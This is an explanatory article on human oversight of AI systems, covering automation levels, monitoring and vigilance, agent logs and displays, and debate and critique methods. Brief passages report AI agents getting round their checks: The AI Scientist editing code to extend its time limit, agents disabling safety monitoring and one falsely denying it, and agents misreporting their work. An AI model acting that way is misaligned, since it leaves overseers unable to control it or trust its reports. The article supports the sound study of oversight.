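# Human-in-the-loop and human-machine group systems for overseeing AI

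## What human-machine oversight systems are

A human-machine oversight system is a group of people and machines that monitors an AI system and intervenes when something goes wrong. In the smallest, one person allows or refuses each action of one AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to do things like run commands or send messages. In the largest, many people and AI systems share information and pool their judgments.

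A hospital tool that looks for bleeding on head scans is a simple case. When a patient arrives with a head injury, a CT scanner takes a series of X-ray images of the brain. The tool marks regions that look like fresh bleeding, attaches a probability and can move the scan up the queue. A radiologist reads the images, writes the report and alerts the neurosurgeons if the patient needs them. The tool is known to do worse when the patient moved during the scan or has had brain surgery, and calcium deposits can also cause errors. Missing a bleed can delay an urgent operation, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

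### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to separate two layers. The task layer holds the people and machines doing the work: the tool, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer holds the people and machines watching that work to reduce its risks. In this case, it consists of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who looks for drift (a change in the tool's performance over time), the software that records diagnoses for audit, and the hours the hospital sets aside for review. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist reading a scan with the tool's help belongs to the task layer, but acts as an overseer when overriding a wrong flag.

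Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation, rather than rely on whoever happens to be nearby. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

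The work itself runs as a loop. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide whether to do anything, and intervene; the intervention changes the task layer, and they monitor the result. This loop can turn at very different speeds:

- In real time, a radiologist corrects the tool's output for one patient before it does harm.
- Over weeks or months, senior radiologists and safety staff study alert rates and clusters of overrides. They can have the tool retrained, or suspend it for some groups of patients.
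- At the level of compliance, regulators and compliance officers compare the tool's record with formal requirements, and they can restrict it or withdraw its certification.

The slower loops catch problems that the fast one cannot. If the tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients than in others, a radiologist checking one scan at a time could correct its errors for years without seeing the pattern.

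Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a network fault keeps a scan from reaching the tool, the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection is harder because the tool is running normally and gives no sign of trouble. The radiologist has to notice that the bright patch it marked is calcium and override it. Synergy requires the radiologist to override the tool when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity. Overreliance (accepting wrong AI advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice) can both prevent this.

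Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system "has human oversight" unless it specifies the level of oversight. For example, a hospital could be well prepared for a network fault and still have nobody who reliably notices when a flag is wrong.

### How much the machine does by itself

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act or complete a decision until a person approves, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

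The same tool can be overseen in both ways. A radiologist must sign the report before any diagnosis leaves the hospital, so the radiologist is in the loop for diagnosis. If the hospital lets the tool reorder the queue without approval, the radiologist is only on the loop for that step, and may not notice that a patient whose bleed the tool missed has dropped to the bottom. For AI agents, the usual way to keep a human in the loop is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action.

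These distinctions date back to research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Deep diving was dangerous, and no robot of the time could do varied work on the seabed alone, so engineers were interested in computers that could manage short stretches of a job between a person's instructions. The report set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to the computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. Levels five and six match the modern terms. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time.

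In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with four functions that designers can automate separately and to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The head-scan tool does much of the analysis and little of the choosing. A coding agent does all four when it reads files, finds a fault, decides on a repair and installs it. A single scale would not show which functions still depend on a person's judgment. The researchers also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, and much of the later research on oversight deals with those changes.

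Researchers dispute how much such scales help in designing systems. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and they never intended the levels as design guidance. Engineers used them that way anyway. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design of highly automated systems, and suggest that the field might give them up. Even if they are right about prediction, the four functions still describe fairly precisely who does what.

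### From partnership to monitoring

The hope that people and computers would each do what they are good at is older than the scales. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours calculating and plotting to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations, because the chance that at least one will occur is often too large to neglect.

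Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. He guessed that it could last 10 years or 500, and conceded that machines alone might eventually do most of the thinking. In some large computer-centred systems that already existed, engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving operators mainly with the functions that had proved "infeasible to automate". Licklider did not count these systems as partnerships.

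Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that leftover job two decades later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

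Taking over from an automated system is harder than controlling the process by hand continuously. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who must take over in seconds can't do that. A takeover also requires more skill than normal operation, because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong.

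Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Most seriously, if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, then checking its decisions as they happen is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", and the operator can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

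The argument rests on laboratory studies of attention and on experience in industry, and it applies more strongly to some arrangements than to others. A radiologist who reads every scan keeps practising, but one who looked only at the scans the tool had flagged would lose much of that practice with normal and borderline images. Evidence of skill loss among doctors and others who work with AI suggests that the worry is real. Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in each shift, simulator training, and machines that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. She added that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She also noted that operators who face frequent alarms get practice in their ordinary work, so the most reliable systems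 may need the largest investment in training.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Rare failures cause a second problem. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs of the head-scan tool. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer stops. The base rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that are wrong. The table uses invented numbers for one reviewer, who has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% in both columns.

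| Of 1,000 outputs | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs stopped | 16 | 160 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable outputs wrongly stopped | 49 | 40 |
| Share of all stops that were right | 16 of 65 (25%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

A reviewer of constant skill is right in four out of five objections when errors are common, but in only one out of four when errors are rare. In the second case, colleagues will start to find the objections tiresome, which gives the reviewer a reason to object less often. Objecting less often lowers both the false alarm rate and the catch rate.

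Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who stops everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception: the overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. Requiring less evidence raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Raising the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate takes better cues or a better reading of them. How much evidence to require depends on the harm each kind of error does. A second look at a healthy patient's scan takes a few minutes, while a missed bleed may be fatal, so a hospital may sensibly accept many false alarms.

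An overseer can miss an error for three reasons. The relevant information may arrive too late or not at all. It may be on the screen but go unnoticed. Or the overseer may see it but misjudge what it means. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, training a radiologist to interpret confidence scores does not help if the software does not display them.

Oversight is also hard to test when errors are rare. If a hospital reviewed the first column's 1,000 outputs and found that 16 of the 20 errors had been caught, it would estimate a catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range requires many thousands of ordinary cases or deliberately planted errors.

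### When an overseer can be effective

Catch rates describe an overseer's performance but not what makes it possible. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person is effective in the role if and only if four conditions are met.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an organisation that ignores the overseer's objections by default.
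- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control** means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so can the job itself. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective however conscientious the person is.
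- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests involved. A recruiter who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the highest-ranked candidates has a conflict of intentions built into the job.

Bainbridge's operators fall short on several of these at once. Boredom wears down their self-control, the computer's speed deprives them of epistemic access, and they lose the skill to use their controls well. Time pressure can have similar effects. A few seconds' warning may be too short for operators to understand the problem, and if they have only a split second to override the system, they lose causal power as well.

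On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An organisation that appoints an overseer without power or information therefore does not transfer moral responsibility to that person. (Legal responsibility and the statutory duties to provide oversight follow other rules.) *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. The result concerns how people felt about their part in the accident and does not show how much better a meaningful choice would have made them at preventing one.

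The four conditions use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" but give no threshold at which an overseer has enough of each. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory and an admissions office need different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Without a threshold, the conditions are more useful for finding defects than for certifying that a system is safe, and a lack of motivation is harder to identify than a missing stop button. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly. It recommends making the work motivating and satisfying so that fitting intentions become more likely.

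Measures that strengthen one condition can weaken another. Overseers who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention and inform themselves better. But if they must write a report every time they override the machine, but not when they accept its output, an overseer who doubts the output and cannot quite say why has a reason to accept it.

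## What people can see of an AI agent's work

A radiologist can look at the same scan that an AI tool analyzed. But someone overseeing an AI agent usually has to work from records, because the agent may open dozens of web pages or edit many files while the person is doing something else. The overseer's epistemic access then depends on what those records contain and whether anyone can read them in time.

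### From action log to alert

Agent software offers its users several kinds of record, often side by side on one screen.

| Record | What it reveals | What it can hide | How much reading it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Each command, click, message and tool result, in order | Why the agent took a step, and what it never looked for | Thousands of words, even for a short task |
| Summary | The main steps and the result | Mistakes inside a single step | A few lines |
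| Plan | What the agent intends to do | Any departure from the plan once work begins | A page or less, before the work starts |
| Written reasoning | Considerations the model writes out as it works | Whatever the model works out without writing it down | A lot, and more as the task grows |
| Explanation | A reason for a result, which the model gives when asked | Whether that reason had anything to do with the action | A paragraph or so per question |
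| Alert | That a particular event has happened | Any failure for which nobody wrote a rule | Almost none until it goes off |

The model writes the plan, the reasoning, the explanations and usually the summary. Other software can record the agent's actions and raise alerts. Many "logs" mix the two kinds of record, with the agent's own descriptions of its steps next to automatic screenshots.

Length is the main problem with full logs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

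Passi and Singh recommend tailoring the record of an agent's work to its reader. An expert doing a high-stakes task probably needs the detailed log, while a novice may need summaries and automatic alerts. But the novice then depends on the builder having foreseen what could go wrong.

### Noticing, understanding and projecting

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The most widely cited account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose an agent is working out whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The overseer might notice the price the agent used for a child's ticket, understand that the agent estimated this price because it could not find the real one, and project that the estimate will distort the final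 figure. An overseer who only noticed the price would not realize there was a problem.

Critics object that the concept of situation awareness can become circular. An investigator may infer from an operator's mistake that the operator lost situation awareness, then cite that loss as the cause of the mistake. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking operators what is happening.

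Passi and Singh place awareness within a wider framework that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. They say effective oversight has four components. Overseers need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and to observe its intermediate steps as well as its output. They also need to control its tools, data and permitted actions, and to be able to intervene in time by pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the work.

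Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to epistemic access, while control and intervention correspond to causal power. Passi and Singh stress that intervention depends heavily on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders emphasised intervention and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

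They also divide oversight into steering before the agent starts, live monitoring while it runs, and auditing afterwards.

### Steering before the work starts

Steering includes setting limits, such as which folders the agent may open, and giving guidance, such as a plan that the person and the agent revise together. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found much steering when they interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others broke large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, or wrote the crucial part of the code themselves when the agent repeatedly misunderstood what they wanted. Some did much less and accepted the default settings.

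Mistakes are easier to notice in a small task, so steering leaves the overseer less to discover later. But steering takes effort, and developers told the interviewers that they could not always know in advance how much instruction an agent needed. The biology team argued over the same question. Its minimal prompts gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, while its maximal prompts also supplied intermediate steps and helper functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but a minimal prompt also made the agent's assumptions easier to see. The team's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. Outside a test, that would matter less than the effort required of the user, who has to do much of the work in order to spell out every step.

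Limits also do little good if the agent can remove them. In 2024 Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Watching while the agent runs

Few of the developers watched their agents at work. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and those who did look at logs or reasoning mainly skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was a side effect of steering, because the tasks were small, so the agents finished quickly and the developers could wait for the result. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

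Live monitoring is more valuable on longer tasks, but these also expose the overseer to the decline in attention that worried Bainbridge. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on this decline, beginning with the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. His 1948 article dealt with long visual searches, and a later monograph showed that people watching or listening for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites later work in which the decline appeared after as little as five minutes, depending on the task. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

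Researchers still disagree about exactly what declines. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from everything else, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while. Each lowers the catch rate. The false alarm rate should also fall if watchers have become more cautious or looked away, but not if they have only become worse at telling signals apart. A manager who sees both rates fall therefore can't conclude that the watcher has become more cautious. Klein and Feltmate also report that many studies recorded so few false alarms that the explanations are hard to separate.

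Many of these experiments used simple signals, such as a brief pause of a clock hand. Following an agent involves reading and judgment, so the experiments don't establish half an hour as a safe or fixed limit for that work. They do give organisations reason to schedule breaks and feedback instead of relying on reminders to concentrate.

A well-chosen display can reduce how much people need to watch an agent. In one of the biology team's tasks, an agent had to classify whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked such work with a plot of the left and right leg positions, which takes a few seconds to read. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong.

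The same plot would miss an indexing error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the code still runs, but each label is attached to the wrong frame. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so Ryo's plot shows what a useful cue looks like but not whether such cues improve live monitoring.

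### Reviewing the finished work

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code, which was hard because they had not written it. One developer spent quite a while working out the code before making a change as small as a font size. Whenever the agent repaired something, developers had to review everything again because it might have changed other things too.

Some developers still read every line. Others relied on shortcuts, most importantly treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of its work. One developer looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. Trusting the plan is understandable after spending an hour refining it with the agent, but the agent wrote it before meeting any obstacles. If the agent later drops a requirement because a file is missing, the plan won't show that.

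Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed outputs for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One shipped a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for a month. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both tend to make the same mistakes.

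Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. They may be right, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

In the biology laboratory, checking only an agent's output would have missed an error. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, but when the team reviewed the procedure, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The numbers were acceptable only because that fly happened to be close to the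 average.

### Whether better displays help people find errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people review an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code, and the user can edit its plan, take over the browser or approve important actions. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

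In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. The person and the agent together got the aquarium calculation wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of those attempts, the agent had estimated the child's price. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

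The researchers then tried three shorter displays, with the full log still available beside them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked whether the agent had met each one, and stated the assumptions it had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
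|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasised the process most, may have encouraged this. However, each display was used for a different set of three tasks, which could explain some of the difference between displays. Participants also spent longest on the specification display and went back to the full log most often when using it.

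For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

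When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistaken verdict with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The sample is small, so chance could explain the difference in time, and the effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

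The study's conditions made checking easier in some ways. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and participants could use the browser freely, so many did the task themselves. That may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. People in a hurry might catch fewer than 54% of the errors with either display, and several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday use.

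### When the agent writes the account

The new display's annotations relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. Better layout could not fix this. The opening study had already produced a simple example. One participant ordered side dishes with a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

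Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they act, and this "chain of thought" may show overseers what lies behind such reports. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they will miss some misbehaviour and the opportunity may not last. Passi and Singh are more sceptical, because the text can be incomplete, wrong or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. Their objection is strongest against explanations a model gives after it acts, because a model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem but can finish the task without truthfully explaining why it acted.

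The opportunity to monitor AI systems appears to be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

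Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported on October 20 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent incidents after taking routine instructions as permission, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

An overseer who cannot rely on an agent's account of its work can still check the results. The person in the pizza case could have opened the cart. A developer can compare the files before and after, or run tests that the agent did not write. If separate software keeps the action log where the agent cannot alter it, the log is good evidence of which commands the agent gave, but not of why it gave them. Another AI system can read a long log and write a critique, but the overseer then has to judge the critique as well.

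Omissions are harder to find, because nothing in the cart or the files points to a source the agent never opened. One participant in the last study could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. The aquarium charged Washington State residents a different price, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

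## Using AI to help people check AI

A human overseer who cannot tell whether an AI system's work is right can ask another AI system for help. The helper may critique the work, argue against it in a debate, or find relevant evidence, but the overseer still decides whether the work is right. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight, because they hope it will let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

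This approach assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, someone who could not find a bug in a thousand lines of code may be able to confirm it once an AI critic points to the line, although the critic can also be wrong.

### Testing non-experts against expert answers

To measure whether AI help makes people better at checking AI, researchers need tasks whose right answers they know but the checkers don't. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts do the task with the AI's help and without consulting the experts, who score the results afterwards. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, who may have no experts to turn to.

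Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant about specialised exam questions, or about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to read. They answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly on their own. The assistant alone scored at most 66% and 67%. People using the assistant reached 75% and 77%, compared with published estimates of 90% and 94% for experts.

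A plain chat window therefore produced complementarity, but the experiment was tiny. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did better unaided than the AI. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers could not do.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had sent the assistant more than one message. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the AI's answer on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone catching an error, and it will stop working once models know everything their overseers know.

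Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects the participants knew little about. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the AI, which scored 75% by itself, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, and the AI again scored 75%. The research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

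### Written critiques

OpenAI built one of the first practical critics, a model trained to describe problems in AI-written code in ordinary language so that a human reviewer could decide which problems were real (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

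Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist. This is plausible because reviewers can check the specific claims in a critique but get no help finding bugs the critic missed.

People also find it hard to check an AI judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Even when they noticed a problem, they often didn't change their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

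### Two systems arguing before a human judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A judge then picks the winner. The proposal relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of experiments from 2024 that gave mixed support for debate. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges could not see. Debate helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. When the judges and debaters had the same information, they found no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer directly.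 Debate may therefore help partly by giving judges facts they lack.

Two newer studies tested human judges with strong or mistaken prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology with 507 people, chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

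| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that when the single adviser argued for a falsehood, people who had started out with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time.

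Debate clearly protected people better, but it did not make them good judges. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, random guessing would have scored 50%, and five commercial AI models scored between 85% and 93% on the same claims before reading any debate. Debate was also compared with an adviser that was wrong half the time, which is a weak baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate helped human judges more than showing them a modern model's own preferred answer. In their first study, people who read AI arguments for both sides did better on questions the AI got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

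### Evidence beside the claim

An AI helper can also collect evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output lead people to defer to it.

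The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers to real users and treated the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the correct verdict. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

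In the first round, 475 people checked sentences without help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, while the AI scored 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The second round tested whether the AI's output helped people rate the hard sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of that output or none of it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% figure is inferred from the published averages.

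| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but made people rely on it too much when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also made people rely on the AI too much. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

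Search results without selected quotations (68.7%) and a one-round debate (64.9%) made little difference. In the debate, raters saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". It didn't cause overreliance, but it was twice as long as any other form of help, and raters may have ignored it.

The researchers then gave the quotations to 264 people and took majority votes on the hard sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, these votes reached 91.3%. Some of the two-point gain over unaided people may come from practice, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

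Practice mattered by the third round, when individuals working unaided scored 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer gave individuals a significant advantage on the hard sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them worse. An organisation that tested its helper only once, on new staff, could therefore keep using it after it had become harmful. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance.

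### Better on average, worse at catching errors

Studies of other tasks found a similar split. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing two AI-suggested answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. The gain was 5.3 points on questions the AI had got wrong, and could have been due to chance.

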